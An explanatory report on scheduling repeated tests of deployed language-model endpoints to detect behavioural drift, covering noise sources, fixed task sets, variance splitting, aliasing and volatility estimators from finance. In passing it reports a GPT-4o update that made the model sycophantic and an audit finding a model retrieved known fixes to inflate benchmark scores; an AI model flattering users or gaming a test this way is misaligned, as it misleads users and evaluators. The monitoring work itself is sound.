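# How Often to Sample a Deployed AI Model to Detect Changes in Its Behaviour

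## What a monitoring schedule has to tell apart

Monitoring a deployed AI model means repeating the same tests after its release to find out whether its behaviour has changed. The models are mostly large language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Most users don't have a copy of the model. They send requests to an endpoint, the address at which a company serves a model under some name, and get text back. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out that the company may change what it serves there without notice, for reasons of safety, cost or infrastructure. A developer, researcher or regulator who relies on the model therefore has to keep testing it. They must decide how often to test and how much to test each time, because testing costs money and results vary from run to run even when nothing behind the endpoint has changed.

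Suppose a model passes 29 of 50 tasks (58%) on Monday and 25 of 50 (50%) on Tuesday. These scores are not enough to tell whether the model has changed. If every result is an independent draw and the model's real chance of passing is 54% on both days, the scores will differ by four or more tasks, in either direction, on nearly half of all such pairs of days. The scores don't show that the model is stable either, because a 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 11. (The arithmetic on this example, here and below, is original to this report.)

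### What a score contains

The problem fits in one line:

yₜ = θₜ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the measured score at time t. The true level, θₜ, is the score the model would get at that moment with unlimited samples, and nobody can observe it directly. The observation noise, εₜ, is the difference between yₜ and θₜ. It comes from the randomness of text generation, the choice of tasks and a few other sources. If the measured score is the mean of m independent samples, each with variance s², the noise has variance s²/m. For the 50 tasks above, s² is about 0.25, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

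Subtracting one score from the next gives

y₂ − y₁ = (θ₂ − θ₁) + (ε₂ − ε₁)

and a monitor wants the first bracket but sees only the sum. The second bracket has a standard deviation of about 10 points in the example, because both days contribute their noise. An observed fall of 8 points is smaller than that.

The true level θ depends on the test as well as the model, although the notation doesn't show this. A different prompt, set of tasks or scoring rule gives a different θ, and a model can rise on one test in the same month that it falls on another. "Behavioural drift" means any change in θ over time, so it is always drift on a particular test.

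### Why a model changes under a fixed name

Some model names are designed to switch to newer versions over time. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes aliases for the Gemini models that switch automatically to each new stable version. Anthropic's short aliases for Claude models from before the 4.6 generation point to the newest dated snapshot, which is a frozen version of a model. Its later model names have no date, but each stays with one snapshot. Anyone who tests through an alias that switches versions should expect sudden changes in behaviour when it does.

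A provider may change a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, but keep its name, so users assume it is the same model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It did not proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the effect to be subtle. A silent update can also swap in a model of a different size, or a quantized one, which stores its weights at lower precision to save money (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, *You've Changed*, 2025).

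Even when a model's weights are fixed, its output can change with the software and hardware that run it, or with the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places ahead of each conversation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on X. Its maker, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Changes to default settings can also affect behaviour. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its programming tool Claude Code, one of three changes behind the complaints discussed in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

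Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months, recording the log probabilities that the endpoints reported for possible next tokens. They flagged 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years of observation, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. Endpoints at the provider Fireworks were each flagged about twice a year on average, while 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes. The count includes only large shifts, because the researchers flagged a change only when a reading jumped at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual level. No provider confirmed a specific change. Of the four that the researchers contacted, two did not answer and two declined to give details.

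### Four shapes of change

The true level of a behaviour can jump to a new value, drift slowly, rise and fall in a regular cycle, or change because of a fault that affects only some requests or lasts only days.

In a step change, the level shifts suddenly and stays at its new value, as after a lasting change to the weights or system prompt. Every later batch adds evidence of the change, so a step becomes easier to detect over time. Suppose the level falls by 8 points and the monitor runs 50 tasks a day. Comparing one day before the fall with one day after it gives noise of 10 points, and comparing ten days with ten days reduces that to about 3.

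In a slow wander, the level makes small, unpredictable movements that add up. A stream of minor updates could produce one. A monitor who only compares each batch with the previous one could miss a large cumulative change. There is little evidence for this pattern. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, followed a single dated snapshot of GPT-4o for three months. They found no upward or downward trend, and weekly averages stayed close to the overall mean. But they tested only one task and a snapshot whose weights were frozen, so their result is weak evidence about models whose weights are replaced under the same name.

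The same experiment is the main evidence for a regular rhythm. Tschisgale and Wulff gave the snapshot one multiple-choice physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They scored the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1, averaged each batch of ten, and searched the averages for cycles. Six cycle lengths stood out, some close to a week and one at 21 hours. Together, the six cycles accounted for 20.3% of the variance, with a difference of about 0.14 between peak and trough. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect, but did not test, that the provider handles heavy traffic in ways that lower quality.

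This rhythm may be smaller than reported, and may not exist. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so noise alone should give averages of ten answers a variance of 0.26²/10, or about 0.0068. The cycle strengths that Tschisgale and Wulff report imply a total variance of about 0.0069 (again an original calculation), which leaves very little that could come from changes in the true level. They also tested each frequency separately at the 5% level. With about 88 frequencies, pure noise would produce about four significant results, and they found six. A rhythm remains plausible and a schedule should allow for it, but 20% looks too high.

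Chauvin and colleagues tracked the same snapshot over the same months and flagged no change. Their result is consistent with a daily rhythm, because their rule compares one 24-hour window with the next, so a daily cycle cancels out. Someone who tests at nine every morning would also see steady scores, but those scores would consistently overestimate or underestimate the day's average.

Partial or short-lived faults are the hardest to catch. If one request in twenty fails outright, a true level of 58% drops to about 55%. That drop is well within the noise of a 50-task batch, although the users who make those requests get nothing of value. Brief faults can fall between batches. OpenAI finished releasing its April 2025 update on a Friday, found over the weekend that the model had become sycophantic (too eager to please and agree), and on the Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.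 A test every Wednesday would have missed the episode. A test that doesn't measure sycophancy would have missed it on any schedule. OpenAI's evaluations before the launch generally looked good, and none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.

### Three choices and two ways to fail

Whoever sets up the monitoring chooses the interval between batches (h), the batch size (m), and how much past data to pool when judging the model's current behaviour.

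A monitor can fail by raising a false alarm when nothing has changed, or by detecting a real change late. With the 50-task batches, a rule that raises an alarm whenever two successive days differ by 8 points or more would do so on nearly half of all days even if the model were perfectly stable, and people would soon start ignoring the alarms. Raising the threshold to 20 points cuts false alarms to about 6% of days, which is still about twenty a year. But the rule then catches a real 8-point step only about one time in seven. Only the first comparison after the step is likely to reveal it, because from the next day on both scores come from the new level and differ only by noise.

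Larger batches ease both problems but cost more, so on a fixed budget they must run less often, which leaves longer gaps in which a short fault can go unnoticed. Averaging over five days reduces the noise to that of 250 tasks without running any extra, but it delays detection. One day after an 8-point step, the five-day average has moved by only 1.6 points, about half the noise that remains in it. And if the level varied during those five days, the average does not describe any particular day. Tschisgale and Wulff similarly argue that when research collects its samples over a long period, more data past a certain point averages over different regimes and does not make the estimate more reliable.

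The right answer to each of these choices depends on how noisy the test is and how fast the true level tends to change. The noise is fairly easy to measure, but the speed of change is much harder, and the best-known study of a changing model shows why.

### The ChatGPT comparison of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tests. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran correctly without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took these results as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

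Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they gave the models 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". In most cases neither version worked through the divisions, so the change was in their default guess. The programming test was similarly flawed because it failed the June version's code for being wrapped in formatting marks. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does in response to a given prompt. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows the main run, regularly alters behaviour, and they saw no evidence here that capability had declined.

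Chen and colleagues revised the paper in October 2023. When they added 500 composite numbers to the primes, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what a model would score by giving the same answer every time. When they stripped the formatting from its code, the score rose from 52% to 70%. The critics were right about what the tests measured. But a developer whose software passed the model's output straight to a compiler would have seen the full fall from 52% to 10%, so 10% was the relevant true level for that developer.

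A monitor needs to compare how much a model's answers change between dates with how much they vary when the same snapshot is run twice. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between the March and June snapshots, while two runs of the same snapshot differed on 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June. The gap is far too wide to be noise, so the model's behaviour did change.

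The study could not show how fast a model's behaviour changes. It compared two versions that OpenAI had openly released as different, so it observed the result of an update, not movement under a pinned name. It also covered only two dates, and a jump on one day in May, a steady slide or repeated swings would all give the same pair of scores. Suppose the level does wander, and let q be its drift rate, the variance of its unpredictable movement in one week. One squared difference gives an estimate of q, but even with noise-free scores and normally distributed movements, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times it. Narrowing the interval takes many observations, and their spacing then starts to matter.

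A share price is also a noisy measure of a moving quantity, since individual trades take place a little above or below the value that traders are trying to track. Economists measure how much prices move using realised variance, the sum of squared price changes, and have had to ask how often to sample prices.

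## Measuring the noise before choosing a schedule

An economist gets one price for each moment and has to infer the noise from the way prices move. A monitor can do better. Running the same test twice within a few minutes gives two scores for what is almost certainly the same model, so the gap between them is noise. Repeats like these, spread over hours and days, show how large the noise is and how much of it a larger batch would remove. (Worked numbers with no named source are original calculations.)

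### Noise that shrinks with more samples

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random, so the same request can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a monitor sends m separate requests, this randomness is independent across them. The resulting noise in their average has variance s²/m, so quadrupling m halves its standard deviation.

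Noise can matter even on long tests. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. They ran each of twelve set-ups ten times on the same 500 software-repair tasks. A set-up's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

Scores can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most probable token and every run should be the same. Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points at that setting, no lower than at the usual ones. One agent's score also fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero, so a monitor who tests there may be tracking a different true score from the one users get.

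Much of the remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes many people's requests together, and the size of the group affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking, and the answers diverge from that token on. The company sent one open-weight model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

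All 1,000 answers were identical with routines that keep the order of additions fixed, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt such routines. They are far from universal, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still warns that the same prompt can give different text at temperature zero depending on what else the server is processing. Someone testing through an endpoint cannot control this.

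Averaging reduces rounding noise. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models on twelve combinations of hardware and group size. At temperature zero, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on a test of 30 mathematics problems, but only 1.04 points on a test of 500. With random sampling on the 30 problems, raising the number of runs from 16 to 64 cut the spread between hardware set-ups from 1.7 points to 0.4 for the same model, and by 30% to 75% for three others. If the noise were independent, four times as many runs would halve the spread, and the results roughly match that, given that each spread comes from only six set-ups.

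At temperature zero and under a steady load, repeated requests can return the same answer word for word, in which case ten requests provide no more information than one. Testing at the temperature users get and averaging the results avoids this problem.

### Why the same tasks should come back each time

A monitor who draws 50 new tasks for every batch adds another source of noise, because some draws are easier than others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this "data noise" from "prediction noise", which comes from generating different answers to the same question. Collecting more answers per question reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

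Re-using the same tasks removes most of the data noise from a comparison between dates. Suppose a test has N tasks, each run once, and the model passes task i with probability pᵢ. If p is the average of those probabilities, then the variance of the score is

- p(1 − p)/N with newly drawn tasks
- the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), divided by N, with the same tasks every time

Reusing the same tasks gives less noise than drawing new ones whenever tasks differ in difficulty, because a task that the model nearly always passes or fails adds little noise. Suppose a model passes half of its 50 tasks 95% of the time and the other half 13% of the time, so that its average is 54%, as in the earlier example. The standard deviation of the noise is 7 points with new tasks for each batch and 4 points with the same tasks, since s² drops from 0.25 to about 0.08. The noise in a comparison of two days drops from 10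 points to under 6.

Real tests show reductions in noise of this size. The agent that scored 31.4% for Bjarnason and colleagues had an observed standard deviation of 1.0 points on a fixed set of tasks. It would have been 2.1 points if they had drawn 500 new tasks for each run. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that lasting differences between tasks accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance in single results on a programming benchmark. With shares in that range, a fixed set would cut the 7 points of noise in the example to between 4.5 and 1.6 points.

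Wang calculates the same effect for two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. A difference between their scores must be 11 points to be statistically significant if the models face different problems, and 8 points if they face the same ones. Averaging many answers to each shared problem lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. A monitor can often detect even smaller changes, because a model tends to find the same tasks hard before and after a small update. When Wang compared models trained from the same starting point, data noise was about a sixth of prediction noise.

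Using a fixed set of tasks reduces coverage. An update may improve performance on the fifty tasks in a set while harming it on thousands of others, and repeating the same fifty more often would not reveal the harm.

The answers to fixed tasks can also leak. If they get into a later model's training data, its score will rise with no gain in ability. A model can also find the answers during a test. Cursor, which sells a programming tool and its own models, audited runs on the public benchmark SWE-bench Pro and judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix, instead of working it out, in 63% of its successful solutions. When Cursor blocked access to the internet and the project's history, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Scores on reused public tasks could therefore rise simply because the answers had become easier to find. It is safer to keep the tasks private and replace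 a few at a time, running old and new ones side by side for several batches so that the change of tasks isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

Prompt wording and scoring rules need the same treatment. In text-labelling tasks, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that minor choices, such as how to phrase a prompt, could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Repeating one version many times doesn't average this effect out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same point about scoring methods and temperature, whose influence shrinks only when researchers average over several designs. To detect change, a monitor can hold these choices constant, provided the judge or human reviewer doing the scoring also stays the same.

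### Conditions that a whole batch shares

All the samples in a batch go out at about the same time, so they may meet the same server load, the same data centre and the same temporary fault. If those conditions lower the scores, they lower the whole batch together. Let b² be the variance that such shared conditions add. The variance of a batch's score is then

b² + s²/m

and no batch size can bring it below b². Strictly, a bad hour moves the true level θ itself, but a monitor looking for lasting changes has to count it as noise.

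The table below uses s² = 0.08, as in the 50-task example, and an assumed standard deviation of 3 points for shared conditions. Batches of more than 50 repeat each task.

| Samples in the batch (m) | Noise without shared conditions | Noise with them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 200 | 2.0 points | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 3.1 points |
| 5,000 | 0.4 points | 3.0 points |

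Taking 25 times as many samples, 5,000 instead of 200, removes only about half a point of noise. Spreading the 200 samples over four batches at unrelated times works better, because it divides b² by four and brings the noise in the batches' average down to 2.5 points.

It remains unclear how large b is for commercial endpoints, but service conditions do vary. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that the same open-weight model can differ in speed, availability and the length of text it accepts, depending on the provider and the time of measurement. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) found that the time to complete a fixed request varied by a factor of up to 69. If a test has a time limit and counts late answers as failures, slow responses during a busy hour will lower the model's score even if the quality of its answers hasn't changed.

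### Splitting the variance with repeat runs

A monitor can estimate b for a particular test and endpoint by repeating an identical batch within an hour, at different hours of one day, and on different days. This is a standard method, which statisticians who study the reliability of exams and ratings call generalizability theory. Researchers first estimate how much variance each source adds, then use the estimates to project how precise a new design would be. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies the method to scores given by language models.

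Take a plan that lasts 14 days. Each day the monitor picks four times at random, and at each time runs two batches within the hour. Every batch has 200 samples, from 50 tasks run four times each. The monitor then calculates three variances:

| Variance of | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two batches in the same hour | s²/m | 0.0004 |
| Hourly averages within a day | hour part + half of s²/m | 0.0006 |
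| Daily averages | day part + a quarter of the row above | 0.00025 |

Subtraction separates the variance due to the hour, 0.0006 − 0.0002 = 0.0004, from the variance due to the day, 0.00025 − 0.00015 = 0.0001. These correspond to standard deviations of 2 points and 1 point, and together they make b² about 0.0005. A routine batch of 50 samples at a random time would then have a variance of 0.0016 + 0.0005 = 0.0021, or a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Most of that variance comes from sampling, so a larger batch would still reduce the noise in this test considerably.

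These estimates are rough. The standard error of the day part is about 0.0001, as large as the part itself, so two weeks of data are not enough to distinguish it from zero. The subtraction can also give a negative number, which a monitor should report as "too small to measure", with an upper limit. The plan needs 22,400 samples, which is affordable for short questions but too expensive for agents that work for an hour on each task. For those agents, a monitor may have to use an estimate of b from a cheaper test on the same endpoint.

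A monitor can estimate s² with fewer runs by saving the result of every task and measuring how often repeats of the same task disagree. This is much more precise than comparing a few batch averages. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from batch averages had about 500 times the variance. Each task needs at least two runs, however. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of sensitivity to prompt wording, ran each question once per wording, so it could not separate run-to-run noise from the effect of the wording.

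Every result also needs a time stamp. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that repeats of the same prompt on the same model account for 10.56% to 33.70% of the variance in creativity scores, but that this share includes the effects of server load and version changes as well as random sampling.

Measuring the noise this way assumes that the model stays the same during the measurement. A silent update halfway through would inflate the estimate of day-to-day noise and make later changes easier to miss. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models on identical tasks for 18 months and found that a change to an endpoint in November 2024 sharply shifted one model's results within a day. Using a dated snapshot lowers the risk, and so does plotting the daily averages to look for a sudden jump before calculating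 anything. An open-weight model running on the monitor's own hardware is a useful control, because the monitor decides when its weights and load change.

### Is there a daily rhythm in GPT-4o?

The GPT-4o experiment by Tschisgale and Wulff is the most detailed public record of how one snapshot's scores vary over hours and days. It used a question from the German Physics Olympiad, on which the model averaged 0.632 at a temperature of 1. If the six reported cycles in the scores are real, a test's result depends heavily on when it is run.

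The variance split gives little support for the reported cycles. In the earlier comparison, total variance (0.0069) exceeded sampling noise (0.0068) by about 0.0001, with a standard error of about 0.0004. This difference estimates the variance from everything the answers in a batch share, so b may be zero and is unlikely to be above 0.03, or 3 points on a 100-point scale. The data rule out a single daily wave with the full reported swing of 0.139, which would have added 0.0024 to the variance, but several weaker cycles are harder to rule out.

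Each of the six reported cycles has an amplitude of about 0.015, while the average of ten answers has sampling noise of 0.26/√10, or about 0.08. Hundreds of readings can reveal a cycle much smaller than the noise in any one of them, but Tschisgale and Wulff measured the cycles in overlapping stretches of about 22 days. In stretches that short, noise alone would produce an amplitude of roughly 0.011 at every frequency.

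Chance alone could also produce peaks this high across about 88 separate tests. For each frequency, Tschisgale and Wulff shuffled the readings 1,000 times to destroy any rhythm and set a threshold that only 5% of the shuffled series exceeded. The settings they report imply a threshold of about 0.00021 in their units of power, and the six peaks lie between 0.00021 and 0.00027. To keep the chance of even one false peak to 5%, the threshold would have to be about 0.00035, which is higher than all six peaks. Pure noise would produce a peak at least as high as the tallest of the six a little under half the time. Peaks that passed the threshold by chance would also appear to explain about 15% of the variance on average, not far below the reported 20.3%.

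Tschisgale and Wulff give a theoretical argument for their pattern. A daily rhythm that changes over the week should produce peaks on either side of 24 hours, at about 21 and 28 hours. They found no peak at exactly 24 hours, but did find peaks at 21.0 and 30.9 hours. With so many frequencies examined, one match and one near miss are weak confirmation. A better test would fit the cycles to the first half of the data and check whether they predict the second half. The data are public, so anyone could run this test.

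Nobody appears to have published a replication. Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Agents of Discovery*, where they had GPT-4.1 agents analyse particle-physics data on five days, including a weekend. Responses came faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service, but average performance stayed relatively stable. But they compared days, not hours, and up to five runs in a day failed, so they could easily have missed a swing of a few points.

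On this evidence, a monitor shouldn't correct scores for the time of day. But guarding against a regular cycle in the scores takes almost no effort, and an unsuspected cycle can do worse than add noise.

### How test times create false trends

Tests at regular intervals can make a fast rhythm look like a slow one. Engineers call this aliasing, and it is why wagon wheels in films sometimes seem to turn slowly backwards. If the rhythm repeats f times a week and the tests are h weeks apart, the scores will appear to repeat |f − k/h| times a week, where k is the whole number that makes the result smallest.

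Suppose scores rise and fall once a day, so f = 7 cycles a week. Testing every 24 hours, say at nine each morning, gives 7 − 7 = 0, and the daily cycle doesn't appear in the results. Testing every 23 hours gives a difference of 0.304 cycles a week, or one cycle every 23 days. Each test starts an hour earlier in the day than the last, so the scores drift down for eleven or twelve days and then climb back, although the model's daily pattern hasn't changed.

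A testing schedule can accidentally drift around the clock, as one with a 23-hour interval does. If a program waits 24 hours after each test finishes and the test takes ten minutes, the starting time slips by ten minutes a day. A daily rhythm will then look like a 145-day cycle, and the first half of that cycle could easily be mistaken for a steady decline over ten weeks.

Testing more often only shifts the problem to shorter cycles. Tschisgale and Wulff took a reading every three hours, so they could not identify any cycle shorter than six hours. A four-hour cycle would have looked like a twelve-hour one. They list this risk among their study's limitations and suggest taking readings at least hourly in future work.

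A monitor who tests daily can remove the false trend by choosing a new random time each day. The daily rhythm then adds random scatter to the scores, which becomes part of b² and shrinks when scores are averaged over several days. For example, a smooth wave with a swing of 8 points from peak to trough adds noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 points to one batch, but only about 1.1 points to a weekly average.

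Rotation works even better when the monitor can wait a few days before judging. The monitor can divide the day into four six-hour slots and use each slot once every four days, at a random minute. An average over the four days then covers the whole daily cycle. The order of the slots should change each round, because a fixed order would bring back a regular pattern. To cover weekly rhythms too, the rotation has to pair every slot with every day of the week, which takes 28 batches. Tschisgale and Wulff similarly advise researchers to spread their measurements over one or more complete weeks.

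Random timing makes two neighbouring scores harder to compare, because they may come from different points in the daily cycle. A monitor who needs to check a suspected change quickly can run an extra batch at the same hour as an earlier one, which removes the effect of the daily cycle from that comparison. If everyone who relies on the model uses it during office hours, the random times should fall within office hours too, since a dip at three in the morning would affect none of them.

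## What financial econometrics found about sampling noisy prices

Economists, who have only one price for each moment, first concluded that sampling too often makes an estimate of price movement worse. They then found that this is true only of methods that ignore the noise. (As before, worked numbers with no named source are original.)

### How noise inflates realised variance

Volatility, written σ, measures how much a price moves at random, as the standard deviation of its percentage changes over a unit of time, usually a year. Banks and investors use it to manage risk and to price options. Economists work with the logarithm of the price because a small change in the logarithm nearly equals the percentage change, or return. In the simplest model, the true log price X moves at random with constant volatility, and its change over a period T has variance σ²T.

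Recorded prices differ slightly from X. Buyers pay a little more than sellers receive, so recorded prices bounce between the two levels even when the value of the share stays the same. Exchanges also round prices to fixed steps. The observed log price is therefore

Yᵢ = Xᵢ + εᵢ

where the noise εᵢ has mean zero and variance a², and the noise in one price is independent of the noise in the next.

Now divide the period into n equal intervals. Each observed return is the true return plus εᵢ − εᵢ₋₁. The true return has variance σ²T/n, which shrinks as the intervals get shorter. The noise adds 2a² however short they are. Realised variance is the sum of the n squared returns, so its expected value is

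σ²T + 2na²

The first term is what the economist wants to know, and the second grows with every extra return. Bandi and Russell (2003) proved in *Microstructure noise, realized volatility, and optimal sampling* that realised variance over any period goes to infinity as the sampling interval shrinks towards zero.

For a share with an annual volatility of 30%, σ²T over one trading day is 0.3²/252, or 0.000357, since a year has 252 trading days. In one second of a 6.5-hour trading day, the true price typically moves by 0.012%. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.15%, or 15 cents on a price of $100, moves the observed price by 0.21% in the same second, about 17 times as much. Realised variance from one-second returns over the day would be about 296 times the true variance.

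Bandi and Russell showed that this estimate, though useless for measuring volatility, can be used to measure the noise accurately. Dividing it by 2n gives an estimate of the noise variance a² that becomes more precise as the number of returns, n, grows. With 23,400 one-second returns, the result would be accurate to about 1%.

### The best interval if nothing corrects for the noise

Sampling less often reduces the bias but leaves fewer returns to add up, so the estimate becomes more erratic. The best n balances the two errors. The squared bias is 4n²a⁴. The variance of the estimate is about 2σ⁴T²/n, because the square of a normally distributed return has a variance of twice its own variance squared. The expected squared error is then roughly

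4n²a⁴ + 2σ⁴T²/n

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives 8na⁴ = 2σ⁴T²/n², and so

n* = (σ⁴T²/4a⁴)^(1/3)

For the share above, n* is about 18, or one return every 21 minutes. This calculation leaves out the smaller contributions that noise makes to the variance. If the noise is normally distributed, including them lengthens the best interval only to 22 minutes. The table uses the fuller formula and gives errors as a percentage of the day's true variance.

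| Interval | Returns | Bias | Random error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 390 | 491% | 49% | 494% |
| 5 minutes | 78 | 98% | 34% | 104% |
| 22 minutes | 18 | 23% | 41% | 47% |
| 65 minutes | 6 | 8% | 62% | 63% |
| 6.5 hours | 1 | 1% | 143% | 143% |

The total error changes little near the best sampling interval. It is 50% when sampling every 15 minutes and 49% when sampling every 30 minutes. Sampling far too often increases the error much more, because the bias keeps rising in proportion to n.

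The best interval depends on the noise and on how many days the economist pools. It falls from 22 minutes to about five if the noise is 0.05% instead of 0.15%. Pooling more days reduces the random error but not the bias in each day's figure. Sampling less often reduces that bias, so the best interval is longer when the economist pools more days. It is about an hour for estimating the same share's average variance over 21 trading days.

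Bandi and Russell give a similar rule of thumb that allows volatility to vary during the day. They estimate the size of the noise from the most frequently sampled returns available, and the size of the true price movements from less frequent ones, such as ten-minute returns, where noise matters less.

### Modelling the noise makes every price useful again

Even at the best interval, the estimate for one day is off by nearly half, and it uses only 19 of the 23,401 prices. *How Often to Sample a Continuous-Time Process* (Ait-Sahalia and Mykland, 2003) confirmed that the best sampling frequency can be finite when prices contain noise. It also showed that once the economist includes the noise in the model, it is again best to sample as often as possible.

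The noise can be separated out because it leaves a pattern in the returns. If one price is recorded too high, the return leading up to it is too large and the return after it is too small. Each εᵢ enters one return with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign, which gives neighbouring returns a covariance of −a². True returns in this model have no such correlation. The correlation between neighbouring observed returns is

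−a² / (σ²T/n + 2a²)

For the share in the example, this is −0.50 with one-second returns, −0.25 with five-minute returns and −0.04 with 65-minute returns.

The variance V and covariance C of the observed returns therefore determine both unknowns: a² = −C and σ²T/n = V + 2C. The simplest correction adds twice the sum of the products of neighbouring returns to the realised variance. This removes the bias, but Zhang (2004) points out in *Efficient Estimation of Stochastic Volatility Using Noisy Observations* that the estimator is not consistent, meaning that its error does not shrink to zero as the prices become more frequent.

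Maximum likelihood uses the data better. It finds the pair of values for σ² and a² that makes the whole observed series most probable. With many prices, its error as a fraction of the true variance is about

√(8a/(σ√T)) × n^(−1/4)

With one price per second, the error in the example is about 6.5%, down from 47% for the best simple sum.

More surprisingly, Ait-Sahalia and Mykland found that sampling as often as possible is still best when an economist wrongly assumes that the noise is normally distributed. The estimate of volatility has the same variance as if the economist had chosen the right distribution. Ait-Sahalia and Mykland conclude that attempts to allow for the noise "cannot do more harm than good".

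That guarantee concerns the shape of the noise's distribution, but the method still assumes that the noise in one price is unrelated to the noise in the next. *Does Anything Beat 5-Minute RV?* (Liu, Patton and Sheppard, 2013) cites work by Gatheral and Oomen showing that the method is sensitive to this assumption. An error that lasts for several prices produces a different pattern of correlation from independent noise, so a model that assumes independence will count some of the error as real price movement.

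### The two-scale estimator

Zhang, Mykland and Aït-Sahalia proposed an approach that avoids fitting a full model. It combines a slow time scale, where noise is a moderate problem, with a fast one, where almost all the measured variation is noise. For example, the fast scale might use a price for every second of the day, and the slow scale might use prices five minutes apart.

1. Calculate realised variance from the prices at 9:30:00, 9:35:00, 9:40:00 and so on.
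2. Do the same for a grid of times that starts one second later, then two seconds later, until there are 300 results.
3. Average the 300 results. This uses every price, so the random error falls, but the average still has a bias of 2n̄a², where n̄ is the number of returns in each grid, about 78.
4. Calculate realised variance from all n one-second returns. Nearly all of it is noise, 2na².
5. Multiply this dense figure by n̄/n, which is 1/300 here, and subtract it from the average.

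In one line, the estimate is

(average of the sparse realised variances) − (n̄/n) × (dense realised variance)

In the example, the sparse average is about 1.98 times the true variance, and the dense figure is 296 times the true variance. Subtracting a 300th of the dense figure, or 0.99, from the sparse average leaves 0.997 times the true variance. The subtraction removes the other 0.3% because the dense figure also includes true movement, and dividing by 1 − 1/300 corrects for this.

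If volatility is constant and the noise is independent, the remaining random error is about 13%, compared with a total error of 104% for a single five-minute grid. A slow scale of about a minute reduces the error to 8%. Most of the improvement over the single grid comes from the subtraction, because averaging the 300 grids without it would leave the 98% bias.

Zhang reports that the error of the two-scale estimator shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/6), where n is the number of prices, so halving the error takes 64 times as many prices. Without noise, the error of realised variance shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many. Zhang's multi-scale estimator reaches n^(−1/4), which takes 16 times as many, and no estimator can improve on that rate when prices are noisy.

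The multi-scale estimator takes a weighted average of realised variances over many time scales, using every price, every second price, every third and so on. The weights add up to one, which preserves the true variance. The noise bias at each scale is inversely proportional to the interval, so the weights are also chosen to make the sum of each weight divided by its interval zero, which cancels the biases. This requires negative weights on the shortest scales, as on the dense grid in the two-scale version.

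If noise lasts for several seconds, part of it is the same at both ends of a one-second return and cancels out. The dense figure then understates the noise in the five-minute returns, so the subtraction removes too little. Making the fast scale longer than the noise lasts avoids this. Aït-Sahalia, Mykland and Zhang (2005), in *Ultra High Frequency Volatility Estimation with Dependent Microstructure Noise*, show that combining two time scales still works when the noise is correlated over time.

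### Averaging prices first, and realised kernels

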